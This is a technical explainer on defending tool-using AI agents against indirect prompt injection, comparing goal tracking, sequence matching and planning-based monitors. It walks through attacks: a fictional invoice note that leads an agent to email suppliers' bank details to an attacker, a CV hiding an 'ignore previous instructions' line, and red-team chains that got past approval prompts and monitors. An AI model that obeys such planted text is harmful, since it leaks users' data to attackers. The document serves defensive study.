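# Tracking the user's goal and detecting harmful sequences of actions in tool-using AI agents

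## Why checking one action at a time is not enough

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading what they return. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like search a mailbox, open a file, or pay a bill. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can plant text in a document to redirect any agent that reads it. Because the agent can also act, the planted text may cause it to leak private data.

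Common safeguards check an agent's actions one at a time, using either a filter that allows or blocks each action or a person who approves it. Some attacks pass these safeguards because every step looks acceptable and only the combination does harm. Two other defences therefore cover the whole session, from the user's first request to the end of the agent's work on it, including any later messages from the user. One records what the user asked for and checks each action against that record. The other looks for sequences of actions that resemble known attacks.

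### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. A program around the model combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with certain arguments, such as `send_email` with a recipient and a text. The model only produces text, so the surrounding program runs the tool. It then adds the tool's output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which generates the next response based on it. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call.

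Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for the company's own agent, using an example in which a user asks it to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass.

The context is all the text the model reads when it chooses its next step, and it grows as the session goes on. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence added at the second step is still there at the fortieth. When the context gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version of the conversation so far. Bolin points out that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Few users will follow them as they happen. The session leaves behind a trace, which is the ordered record of its tool calls, arguments and results.

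### Indirect prompt injection

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in content the agent reads, such as a web page or document, to redirect the agent. The attacker needs no access to the agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so.

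David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in December 2025 that the weakness lies in how language models work. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no separation between commands and data, so the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's hidden line are both just text. In a database, a programmer can keep the two apart by using a type of query that ensures a customer's name is never run as a command, whatever the customer typed. Training a model to favour real instructions helps, as does marking outside content as data, but he doubts that either will ever completely eliminate the weakness.

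An injected instruction can do more to an agent than cause a bad answer. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), it can change which tool the model picks, the arguments it fills in, or how it interprets results from earlier calls. Changed arguments matter most in what follows, because the agent can keep doing the right task with the right tool while using a value the attacker chose.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But even at 0.5%, about one attempt in 200 succeeds, and an attacker who can send a company invoices can send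 200 of them.

The planted text has also become harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the most effective real attacks as closer to social engineering (manipulation by deception) than to blunt commands. Its example is a chatty work email about a restructuring, which mentions in passing that the reader's AI assistant has full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside system. In testing, that email worked half the time with one particular user request. In OpenAI's experience, filters that scan incoming text usually miss such attacks because they would have to detect a lie, often without the facts needed to do so. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions, written to manipulate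 both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

### The invoice example

In this fictional case, an employee in an accounts department tells an agent, "Compare this month's invoices with our purchase orders and email me the mismatches." The agent can read the accounts system, create files and send email. It takes five steps.

1. `list_invoices`: the agent gets a list of the month's invoices.
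2. `read_invoice`: the agent opens each invoice. One of them carries a note that disputes must be copied to an "audit" address. The address is outside the company and belongs to the attacker.
3. `read_purchase_orders`: the agent fetches the orders and compares them with the invoices.
4. `create_file`: the agent writes the mismatches to a file. The invoices show the suppliers' bank details, and the agent includes these in the file.
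5. `send_email`: the agent sends the file to the user, with the "audit" address in copy.

The user and the attacker both get the report, which includes the suppliers' bank details and a list of disputed payments. That is most of what a fraudster needs to write a convincing false demand for payment.

A per-call filter checks each tool call against fixed rules before the call runs. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), the rules are a list of permitted tools, a list of permitted resources, and conditions on the call's arguments and the state of the system. A call breaks the policy if it fails any of these rules, so a bank transfer that uses a permitted tool still fails if the amount is over the limit.

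Steps 1 to 3 read records that the agent has to read. Step 4 writes a file where the agent may write. Step 5 uses a permitted tool, and the user's own address is on the email. The operator could stop this attack with a rule against outside recipients, but that rule would also stop the agent from emailing suppliers, which people in accounts departments do all day. If the rules allow outside mail, a check of step 5 alone has no reason to block it, because the call contains only addresses, a text and a file name. Step 5 is wrong because the outside address came from an invoice, the attached file holds bank details, and the user didn't ask for the report to go to anyone else.

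OpenAI's engineers say an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. In the invoice example, the source is at step 2 and the sink is at step 5, so a filter that receives one call at a time never evaluates both together.

The same gap appears outside email. *Tether* (2026) describes a rule that lets an agent upload a specific report file to GitHub. The agent uploads the report, copies a private data file into it, and uploads it again. The rule allows the second upload because the file name and destination have not changed.

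A person who approves each step is more likely than the filter to catch the attack, though perhaps not by much. The first prompts are all requests to read invoices and orders, and the person approves them. The prompt for step 5 lists the recipients and the attachment, and a careful reader might question the unfamiliar address. But "audit" is an ordinary word in an accounts department, and the prompt does not show where the address came from or what the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) concludes that reviewers cannot detect this kind of attack by approving single actions, and that even with a full log they can detect it only if they are willing to piece the events together.

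Many people do not read the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traced 105 of 290 problem reports in part to the user's review of the agent's actions. In 80 reports, the actions were approved automatically. Some users turn the prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of them in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so even an attentive user had little to judge by. An agent's closing message is no better as a warning. The agent would truthfully tell the employee that it had found the mismatches and sent the file. The employee may later notice the extra address on the email, but by then the attacker has the file.

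### What Microsoft's testers found

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, summarized twelve months of tests on deployed agents in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (4 June 2026), a revision of a list Microsoft first published in April 2025. The testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. Sometimes they wore people down with requests or took advantage of systems that do not ask for approval every time. They also built chains of actions in which no single step clearly called for review, although the outcome did. Such a chain is a compound action, meaning a set of actions that are each acceptable alone but whose combined effect the user or operator would refuse.

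In several of the tests, approval prompts gave no protection because no step in the attack triggered one. The testers planted content outside the system, a user started the agent in the normal way, and the attack ran to the end with no further human action. The results included stolen data and movement from one computer system into others.

The post also describes context contamination, in which an attacker introduces content early in a session that biases later steps without looking harmful at any one of them. The note in the invoice example is a fairly crude injection because it contains an instruction. If the invoice had only listed the "audit" address as the usual contact for disputes, a filter looking for planted commands would find none, but the address would still be in the context at step 5, when the agent fills in the recipients. Microsoft's testers found this kind of attack highly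 effective and hard to detect. Detecting it required analysing behaviour over the full session, which most of the systems they tested could not do.

These findings deserve weight because they come from deployed systems, whereas most research uses test environments. They are imprecise, though, because the post gives frequencies in words, such as "very high frequency", rather than counts. It does not state how many systems the team tested or how many attempts failed, so a reader cannot tell whether "very high" means a third of the tests or nearly all of them. The ranking is probably still sound as the judgement of people who did the work. Microsoft's recommendations include both better approval prompts and closer monitoring of the session.

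### Two defences that use the whole session

In goal tracking, the system stores what the user asked for in a goal record, which it keeps outside the context and which only trusted sources can change. Before an action runs, a monitor (a program or model separate from the agent) runs an alignment check, which tests whether the action serves the goal record. In the invoice example, the record would be roughly "compare invoices with orders and email the mismatches to the user". Copying the file to a third party doesn't serve that goal, so the monitor should flag step 5. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains that the author of a web page may decide what the page contains but may not redefine the task of a user whose agent reads it. Likewise, a supplier may state on an invoice what the customer owes, but the customer decides who receives its internal report.

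Sequence matching compares the trace so far with a set of attack patterns, general descriptions of harmful sequences such as reading private data and then sending it outside. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) takes this approach, judging how a whole interaction unfolds. Its patterns include harmless fetches that lead to a sensitive read and an external send, and a steady climb from low-risk to high-risk tool calls. Steps 2, 4 and 5 of the invoice example roughly match the first pattern. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) turns a similar pattern into a rule that a session can't send anything outside after reading confidential material. Such a monitor can work without information about what the user wanted, but it needs a memory of the session. Without one, the monitor in *NEXUS*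 (2026) missed every critical step of the multi-step attacks.

One defence checks whether an action serves the user's goal, and the other checks whether the sequence of actions resembles an attack. Small changes to the invoice example would make the two disagree. If the user had asked the agent to send the mismatches, bank details included, to the company's outside auditors, the sequence would still look like theft, but the goal record would show that the user wanted it. If the planted note had instead led the agent to mark one false invoice as paid, the agent would not be sending out private data, and there might be no attack pattern to match. The alignment check could still flag the action, because the user asked only for a comparison.

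The two defences sometimes appear together under the name "session-level intent detection". Microsoft's post does not use that phrase. It comes from an unsigned 2026 course page, *Microsoft Failure Mode Taxonomy as Red Team Framework*, which comments on the red team's findings. The page lists three mechanisms: tracking the user's intent, detecting compound actions, and putting a time limit on approvals so that an old one does not cover a new action. In the page's worked example, a billing task much like the invoice example, a person approves the steps one by one, whereas the chains that Microsoft singled out needed no human action after the start.

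### Three measures

Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes correctly. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions or actions that a detector flags.

Attack success rate and utility have to be judged together, because a monitor that blocks every action has an attack success rate of zero but leaves the user with an agent that does nothing. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test environment for prompt injection, therefore measures utility both with and without an attack. *Kairos* (2026) reports that its defence, also called Kairos, cut attack success on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%. Utility without attacks stayed about level, at 85.1% compared with 82.7% for the undefended agent. Two rival defences also reduced attack success, but agents using them completed fewer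 than half of the harmless tasks. All these figures come from the developers of Kairos.

A monitor's false positive rate can be much higher per session than per action. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent. A harmless session of five actions then has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.98⁵), and one of 200 actions has about a 98% chance.

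## Recording what the user asked for

To judge step 5 of the invoice example, a monitor must use the employee's one-sentence request to decide about an email address the request never mentions. The system does most of this reasoning when it writes the goal record, ideally before the agent opens any invoices.

### What the record holds

The record needs to contain more than a statement of the task. "Email the mismatches" describes an email to the user, but read loosely, it also allows copying in somebody else. The record therefore also needs to list the data the agent may access, the recipients it may contact and the effects it may have, such as creating files or changing payments. It also needs to specify who may change the record, because otherwise an attacker could edit it instead of targeting the agent.

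Designs differ in how they record the request. *MasDrift* (2026) proposes a defence in which a separate model reads the user's request and writes exactly one rule for each tool. Each rule gives the tool's permitted scope and one of three stages: the request already authorises the tool, the tool needs further approval, or the agent may never use it. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) adds a list of what must happen before the task is finished and what evidence would prove it. An agent that sends the report and then starts reading payroll files has left the user's task, but a monitor can detect this only if it has a definition of when the task is finished.

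For the invoice example, the record might look like this. The operator is the company that runs the agent.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Compare this month's invoices with purchase orders and report mismatches | User's words |
| Data | Read this month's invoices and the purchase orders | User's words |
| Recipients | The user's own address | "Email me" |
| Effects | Create one file and send one email; change nothing in the accounts system | Inferred from the task |
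| Bank details in the report | Not stated | None |
| Finished when | The user has the email | Inferred from the task |
| Who may change this record | The user, within the operator's limits | Operator's rule |

With this record, step 5 violates the recipients line, so the monitor doesn't have to decide whether an "audit" address looks suspicious. Step 4 is harder to judge because the employee might need the bank details to resolve a mismatch, or might be alarmed to find them in an email. The last column is there because a monitor has more reason to block an action that breaks a stated limit than one that breaks a guessed one.

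### Ways of making a record

The simplest method is to store the user's words as typed. No model can misread the request when it is recorded, and anyone who reviews the session later can see exactly what the user wrote. AlignmentCheck, an open-source monitor, uses the original request as its goal. But the monitor must still interpret the request at each action, such as whether "email me" rules out a copy to anyone else, and by then it may be reading an attacker's text alongside the request.

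Alternatively, a model can interpret the request once, at the start. It might produce a list of instructions, as in the defence Task Shield, or rules that an ordinary program can enforce. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system built at Google, uses rules. Its model receives only the user's prompt and the tools' documentation, so an attacker who controls a web page or an invoice cannot influence the rules. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", the rules require the agent to read the transaction list first. The agent can then send money only to someone on that list who paid the user in the past week, and only the matching amount.

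To test the rules, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker completely controlled the agent, and checked whether the rules still allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, the rules blocked 93% to 95% of 949 attacks. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, the researchers wrote 212 attacks that misuse the tools each task needs. The rules blocked 65% of them, compared with 32% for a simple list of permitted tools. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of content, such as what the agent writes in a file, which fixed rules can't check. Writing the rules was also slow, taking 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model, while an unprotected agent finished the whole task in 12 to 62 seconds on average.

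*Progent* (2025) reports that simpler rules, also drafted by a model from the request and the list of tools, cut attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%. So a model can infer a lot from one short request, at least on the kinds of task in these benchmarks.

Sinha and Zaharia's *Permission isn't purpose* describes a method in Omnigent, an agent system from the data company Databricks. The user describes the session's purpose in plain language, the agent drafts a policy, and the policy takes effect only when the user approves it. If the agent runs without a user present, its owner fixes the purpose at design time. The policy can permit a tool, deny it or require a person's consent, and it denies anything it doesn't list.

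Omnigent gives the agent no tool for editing or removing a policy, because a malicious note might lead the agent to widen its own purpose. The agent may propose an additional policy, but a person has to approve it. One denial overrides any number of permissions, so a new policy can't allow what an existing one denies.

In the Databricks demonstration, an agent checks the quality of a customer table and posts a summary to a dashboard. One field in the table contains a fake system note with an instruction to give an outside "auditor" access to the data. Without a declared purpose, the agent grants the access and logs it as routine. When the purpose is declared, the policy allows the read, refers the dashboard post to a person and denies the grant. This is a single demonstration by the vendor of a product still in alpha, and the attack was easy to stop because a quality check never needs the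 access-granting tool. The invoice task needs `send_email`, so a policy that only checked whether the tool was permitted would let the attacker's copy through. Sinha and Zaharia acknowledge that the declared purpose controls which actions run, and that controlling the data passing through them is left to other policies.

Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a paper from Microsoft, start from the agent and leave the request aside. Their Intent Profile is a standing description of what an organisation deployed the agent to do. A model extracts it once per agent from the organisation's policies, the description of the agent's role, and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, the organisation's policies come first and the developer's configuration last. A lower source may fill in what a higher one leaves open but can't permit what it forbids.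 The finished profile has five parts:

- the agent's purpose
- the workflows it may carry out
- the tools it may use, and under what conditions
- the data it may use
- what it must refuse or pass to a person

The sources do not include the user's request, because Copty and colleagues treat users as possibly mistaken or malicious and judge their requests against the profile. That suits a company worried about staff misusing an agent, but it helps the employee with the invoices less. A profile for an accounts agent would probably allow it to compare invoices and email outsiders, since accounts staff do both. Only the employee's request restricts this report to the intended recipient. The profile therefore works better as an outer limit on the goal record than as a substitute for it.

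### Testing the Intent Profile

Copty and colleagues tested the profile on finished AgentDojo sessions. They ran four undefended agents, all using the model GPT-4o, on office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, and attacked them with eleven automated injection techniques. This gave 10,536 usable sessions, of which 10,439 contained an attack and 97 did not. The attacker achieved their goal in 2,480 sessions. AgentDojo labels these outcomes largely by checking the state of the simulated environment, without using another model as a judge.

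Four monitors, also using GPT-4o, then scored each session from 0 to 1. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random successful attack higher than a random session of any other kind. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect monitor gets 100%. The table also gives precision (the share of flagged sessions that were successful attacks) and recall (the share of successful attacks that the monitor flagged), both at a flagging threshold of 0.5.

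| Monitor | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, no information about the agent | 84.3% | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| Trace and raw agent configuration | 89.7% | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| AlignmentCheck, with the user's request as the goal | 90.9% | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| Trace and Intent Profile | 94.9% | 75.9% | 93.3% |

The profile-based monitor scored 10.6 points higher than the monitor that had only the trace, and 4.0 points higher than AlignmentCheck. About half of the 10.6-point gain came from having the agent's configuration, and the other half from organising it into a profile.

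In a second experiment with a similar result, a model sorted 887 synthetic interactions with 35 agents into legitimate, out-of-scope, abusive and malicious. Its average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 43% with no information about the agent, 45% with the raw policies and configuration, and 79% with the profile. Models wrote and screened these samples, though a manual review of 100 found 98 correctly labelled. A monitor seems to make better use of a structured entry than of the same facts in loose prose, and this finding applies reasonably well to goal records.

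The AgentDojo result doesn't show whether a standing profile describes the goal better than the user's request does. All four monitors received the request, including the one in the table's first row, so the monitor with the best score had both the request and a profile. The profiles in this test also contained rules about how far to trust tool outputs and where a tool's arguments may come from. These rules are close to instructions for spotting an injection, and the comparison can't separate their effect from the effect of knowing the agent's purpose.

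It also gives very little evidence about false alarms on ordinary work. Besides the successful attacks, the dataset held 7,959 sessions in which an attack failed and only 97 with no attack. The AUROC therefore mostly measures how well a monitor tells a hijacked agent from one that ignored the attack. At the 0.5 threshold, the precision and recall figures imply roughly 100 false alarms for AlignmentCheck and more than 700 for the profile-based monitor. Copty and colleagues point out that the monitors' scores aren't on the same scale, and that theirs does better at most thresholds. That may be right, but an operator would need many harmless sessions to choose a threshold, and the experiment had few.

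### What users leave unsaid

The invoice record has one entry marked "not stated", but a careful drafter could have added many more, such as whether the agent may open last month's invoices if this month's refer to them, or whether it may email a supplier to clear up a mismatch. People leave these details out of their requests because a colleague would know them.

Agents often miss requirements that the user leaves unstated. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios with such requirements, for example a privacy boundary that the agent could discover by looking around. The best model passed 48.3% of them. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared full requests with ones that left the constraints vague or missing. When the constraints were vague or missing, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points,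 which an operator who measured only task completion would hardly notice.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied harmless but vague requests to maintain software and servers. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, keeping the correct action the same and varying how clearly the request named the action, its target and the potential damage. Across five combinations of model and agent software, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted went beyond the intended target or scope. When the request named the target exactly, 67.9% of those runs were safe and correct, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest references, such as "the old one". The models were mostly small, and the researchers had switched off confirmation prompts, so the rates may not apply to stronger agents with a person watching.

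A goal record inherits these gaps, and the drafter can make it too loose or too strict. In Sapien, a broad request such as "handle my inbox" produces rules that permit almost anything one might do with an inbox. If the user says "reply to Bob" and there are two Bobs, the rules allow a reply to either, and one may be the attacker. Another rule was too strict because it required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's prompt, while the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Sapien's agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than unprotected agents did. Of the 20 task runs in which the rules blocked a call, 11 failed. Similarly, in the invoice record, "send one email" stops the agent from sending a correction, and "send email as needed" allows the "audit" copy.

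The system could detect that a request is vague and ask the user to clarify it before writing the rules, which Tiffany and colleagues suggest as future work. The agent is a poor judge of when to ask. In tests by Ji and colleagues, the share of runs that ended in a question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%, depending on the model and the software around it. Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, since a question like "which branch do you mean?" is easy to ask. They were almost as likely to go ahead when a mistake would affect a shared production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). The software around the agent should therefore probably decide when to ask about a risky effect.

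Questions also add to the prompts that many users already don't read. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. A careless yes to a question does more harm than one to an ordinary approval prompt, because the answer enters the goal record and can authorise actions for the rest of the session.

The other reply is to take defaults from the agent's role, and something like the Intent Profile would suit this well. An accounts agent could leave bank details out of emails unless the user asks for them. Defaults take none of the user's time, but the operator writes them for the typical case and they fail in unusual ones. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts the policy in advance and uses traces of harmless tasks to find rules that are too strict, which helps with problems that have already come up.

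It seems sensible to combine the two, using defaults for reading and asking the user about actions whose effects leave the company or can't be undone. Allowing agents to read freely still carries risk. On AgentDojo, 16% of the attacks that Sapien's rules failed to exclude relied on loosely restricted reading tools, including one in which the attacker only needed the agent to visit a web address.

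### Changing the record

The record changes when the user answers a question or has second thoughts. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of legitimate change: the user reveals a detail, revises one, or switches to another task. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) represent changes as edits to a set of goals *G*. Adding a goal *g* gives *G* ∪ {*g*}, deleting it gives *G* \ {*g*}, and replacing it with *g′* gives (*G* \ {*g*}) ∪ {*g′*}. If the employee writes "send it to my manager instead", the edit replaces the address on the recipients line and leaves the rest of the record unchanged.

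Their experiments also show that storing every message isn't enough, because models often fail to work out the final request from them. Eight models solved 58% to 64% of 125 tasks perfectly when the user stated the final request at once, but only 18% to 26% when the same request emerged from a conversation with many changes. Conversations with as many turns but no changes did little harm, so length was not the main cause. For one model, an up-to-date list of the active requirements raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfect list raised it to 0.549, still well short of the 0.778 for a single clear request. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues could not show that the list worked better than a plain recap with the same computing budget. They tested agents doing tasks, but a monitor that reads the user's messages verbatim must also work out which requirements still apply.

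Only the user and the operator may make these edits. If tool results could change the record, the note in the invoice could add the "audit" address to the recipients line, and step 5 would pass the alignment check. The rule depends on the words in a user's message being the user's own. An employee who pastes a supplier's email into the chat puts the supplier's words into the trusted channel, so the system should treat pasted text as outside content where it can recognise it.

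The same rule helps distinguish a change of topic from drift, in which the agent moves away from the user's goal without the user's approval. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measures drift as the distance in meaning between the session's current content and its original purpose, on a scale from 0 to 2. Distance alone would be misleading in the invoice example. If the employee finishes the invoices and asks for a holiday rota, the distance is large, but the change is legitimate. The copy to the "audit" address adds almost no distance. It is more useful to check whether a message from the user accounts for the change.

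A model still has to recognise that a message like "now do the holiday rota" replaces the task. *Observability and Attack Detection*, an unsigned course text, describes a reasonable approach in which a model proposes an edit to the record based on the user's messages, and fixed rules check the edit before the system stores it. The course gives no test results. This approach protects the record from planted instructions only if the model reads nothing but trusted messages.

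Sometimes the model has to read more than that, because a tool result shows what the task requires. In *Progent*, a model first decides, without seeing the result, whether this kind of tool call might require new rules. If so, it reads the result and drafts them. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no tool calls that the current policy blocks. Otherwise, it needs approval. A theorem prover compares the two policies, so the result of the check doesn't depend on whether an injection fooled the model.

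In the invoice example, a model that had read the planted note could still remove the purchase orders from the permitted data. The comparison would then fail, but no data would leak. If the model tried to add the "audit" address, the system would stop and ask for approval, so the protection would depend on who or what responds. Progent lets an operator choose automatic denial, automatic approval, separate rules for each tool or a human reviewer. Under automatic approval, the attacker's address would be permitted.

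Some requests can't be completed if every wider policy is denied, even though that would be safest. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes a task in which the agent must invite the person named in Bob's message and add her to the channels listed there. The user authorised the invitation, but the name and channels appear only in a message someone else wrote.

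## Deriving sub-goals from their source

When a user asks an agent to invite the person named in Bob's message, the request alone doesn't determine what the agent should do next. Most tasks are like this to some degree. The goal record holds the user's goal, but the agent works towards it through sub-goals, intermediate aims such as "open the invoices" or "send the report". It picks most of these after it starts reading text written by other people.

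He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the context at step *t* as

*H*ₜ = (*T*, *A*₁ … *A*ₜ₋₁, *O*₁ … *O*ₜ₋₁)

where *T* is the user's task, each *A* is an earlier action of the agent along with any reasoning it wrote at the time, and each *O* is what the tools returned. The model chooses its next action from all of this. In the invoice example, *O*₂ contains the planted note, so the note is part of the input to steps 3, 4 and 5. The agent can also copy the note's claim into its own reasoning. If it writes at step 3 that disputes go to the "audit" address, the claim becomes part of *A*₃, and deleting the invoice from the context would no longer remove it. Context contamination relies on this inheritance.

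Re-derivation can break it. Before a step, the system derives the sub-goal from only the goal record and other trusted inputs, then compares it with what the agent proposes to do. At step 5, the two derivations look like this.

| | From the full context | From the goal record and trusted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The request, the invoices with the planted note, the orders, the agent's own reasoning | The request, the user's address, the fact that the file exists |
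| Premises | The user wants the mismatches by email; disputes must be copied to "audit" | The user wants the mismatches by email |
| Sub-goal | Send the file to the user and to "audit" | Send the file to the user |

No trusted input calls for a second recipient, so the system doesn't have to decide whether the note is malicious. This reasoning doesn't cover the bank details, because both derivations send the same file and neither includes a check of its contents.

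A much simpler remedy is to repeat the user's request after each tool result, so that the goal is always near the end of the context. The planted note also remains in the context, so the model can still follow it. In tests by He and colleagues with Gemini 2.5 Flash, repetition only cut average attack success from 16.9% to 15.2%. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a larger drop with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Cognitive Control Architecture (CCA)*, from 12.0% to 5.0%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 89.7% to 59.8%.

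### Planning before reading

A planted premise can't affect a plan that the system finished before the agent read anything. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (March 2025), is an early and strict version of this idea. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that CaMeL takes both the order of the tool calls and the flow of data between them from the user's request and runs them in its own interpreter, so untrusted content can't alter the execution even if it misleads the model. For the invoice task, the plan would fix the user's address as the recipient, so the note couldn't add anyone to the email, though it might still corrupt the list of mismatches.

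The drawback is that the plan can't include a step that becomes necessary only after the agent reads something. In tests by He and colleagues, who developed a rival defence, none of the attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 38.0% of harmless tasks with it, compared with 57.6% without. CaMeL's own developers might have got better results, but a second rival team found a similar drop with another model, so the drop is probably real.

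Liang and colleagues loosen the plan and allow exceptions. Their system works in four steps:

1. A model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes an Intent Graph, a diagram of the planned calls and their permitted order.
2. The graph gives a source for each argument, for example a placeholder that stands for the output of the second call.
3. Before each call, ordinary code checks that the call comes next in the graph and that its arguments came from the right source, which must be the user's instruction or an approved earlier call.
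4. If a call fails either check, a second layer scores it. The system blocks the call, or approves it and adds it to the graph.

In the invoice example, the graph would take the recipient from the user's instruction, so the "audit" address would fail the check at step 5. This works because only the user's instruction should supply the recipient. If the task were to pay the invoices, the account numbers would properly come from `read_invoice`, and a fraudulent number in a forged invoice would pass the check.

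The second layer adds up four scores between 0 and 1:

*S* = 0.1 *S*(meaning) + 0.7 *S*(necessity) + 0.1 *S*(source) + 0.1 (1 − *S*(risk))

They measure how close the action is in meaning to the user's goal, how necessary it is, how trustworthy its source is, and how much harm the tool can do. The system approves the action if *S* is at least 0.5. With these weights, the necessity score nearly decides the outcome alone. A necessity score of 0.72 is enough for approval even if the other three terms are zero, and the risk score for a bank transfer, the highest possible, lowers *S* by only 0.1. A language model assigns the necessity score, and its input includes the latest tool result, which an attacker may have written. The Intent Graph does re-derive sub-goals, but planted text can influence the layer that overrules it.

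That may not matter much in practice. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 12.0% to 0.3% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 29.5% to 0.5% with Kimi K2, while the share of harmless tasks the agents completed fell by about two percentage points. But Liang and colleagues used four fixed injection templates, so these tests included no attempts to manipulate the scoring model.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, derive limits from the request in place of a full plan. A component called the intent anchor reads only the user's query, and produces a rough outline of the work and a set of constraints. For a travel query, these might restrict the agent to travel services and to payments to merchants. The remaining components work within those constraints:

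- A model rewrites tool descriptions and tool results as neutral statements, without commands or false urgency.
- The agent drafts several possible routes to the goal without running any of them.
- A verifier rejects any route that breaks a constraint, such as a payment to a private person. It then judges whether the route is a necessary step towards what the user asked for.
- If a route fails, the agent goes back and tries another.

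Lin and colleagues also found a weakness in planning before reading, because a planner has to read its tools' descriptions, which an outsider may have written. Their benchmark, SIREN, has 959 cases in which the attacker controls a tool, alongside 949 ordinary injections from AgentDojo. In one group of cases, the tool's description contains a false system rule that the agent is told to follow. With Qwen3-max as the agent, these attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time against CaMeL and 16.1% against VIGIL. Sapien's rules would presumably have the same weakness whenever an outsider wrote the tools' documentation.

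Across all the tool attacks, VIGIL cut attack success from 73.8% to 8.1% with Qwen3-max and from 58.9% to 12.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The intent anchor accounts for only part of this reduction. With Qwen3-max, removing the anchor raised attack success to 15.3%, whereas removing the verifier raised it to 45.1%. With Gemini, the agent completed 65.3% of harmless tasks without VIGIL and 40.8% with it, a relative drop of more than a third, which Lin and colleagues describe as moderate.

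### Tracing an instruction to its text

Some tasks are hard to plan in advance because they depend on what the agent finds. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes IntentGuard, a system that lets the agent read everything and then traces each instruction the agent is about to follow back to its source. An unrelated defence has the same name.

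IntentGuard takes the full prompt as input, with each segment marked as trusted or untrusted. It supplies the first words of the model's reasoning so that the model starts by listing the instructions it intends to follow. When the model finishes reasoning, IntentGuard makes it revise the list. A program then compares each listed instruction with every stretch of the prompt by counting shared words. If the best matches are in an untrusted segment, IntentGuard alerts the user, or masks the matching text and runs the model again. In the invoice example, the list would probably include "copy disputes to the audit address", and the program would find those words in an invoice.

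This adds little overhead, because the model writes the list in the same run as its answer and the matching takes less than a tenth of a second.

Kang and colleagues tested IntentGuard against attackers who knew exactly how it worked. In the strongest attack, another language model kept rewriting the injection, using the agent's reasoning as feedback. IntentGuard reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 72.3% to 9.2% with Qwen3-32B, and from 73.1% to 10.4% with gpt-oss-20B. It raised no false alarms on harmless tasks.

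The method depends on the model listing what it intends to do. To check whether it does, Kang and colleagues compared the lists with the agent's actions under the strongest attack. They report that the model carried out 10.9% of the instructions without listing them. It carried out only 30.2% of the instructions in total, so more than a third of those it acted on were missing from the list. An attacker who learns to cause such omissions reliably would get past the tracing step.

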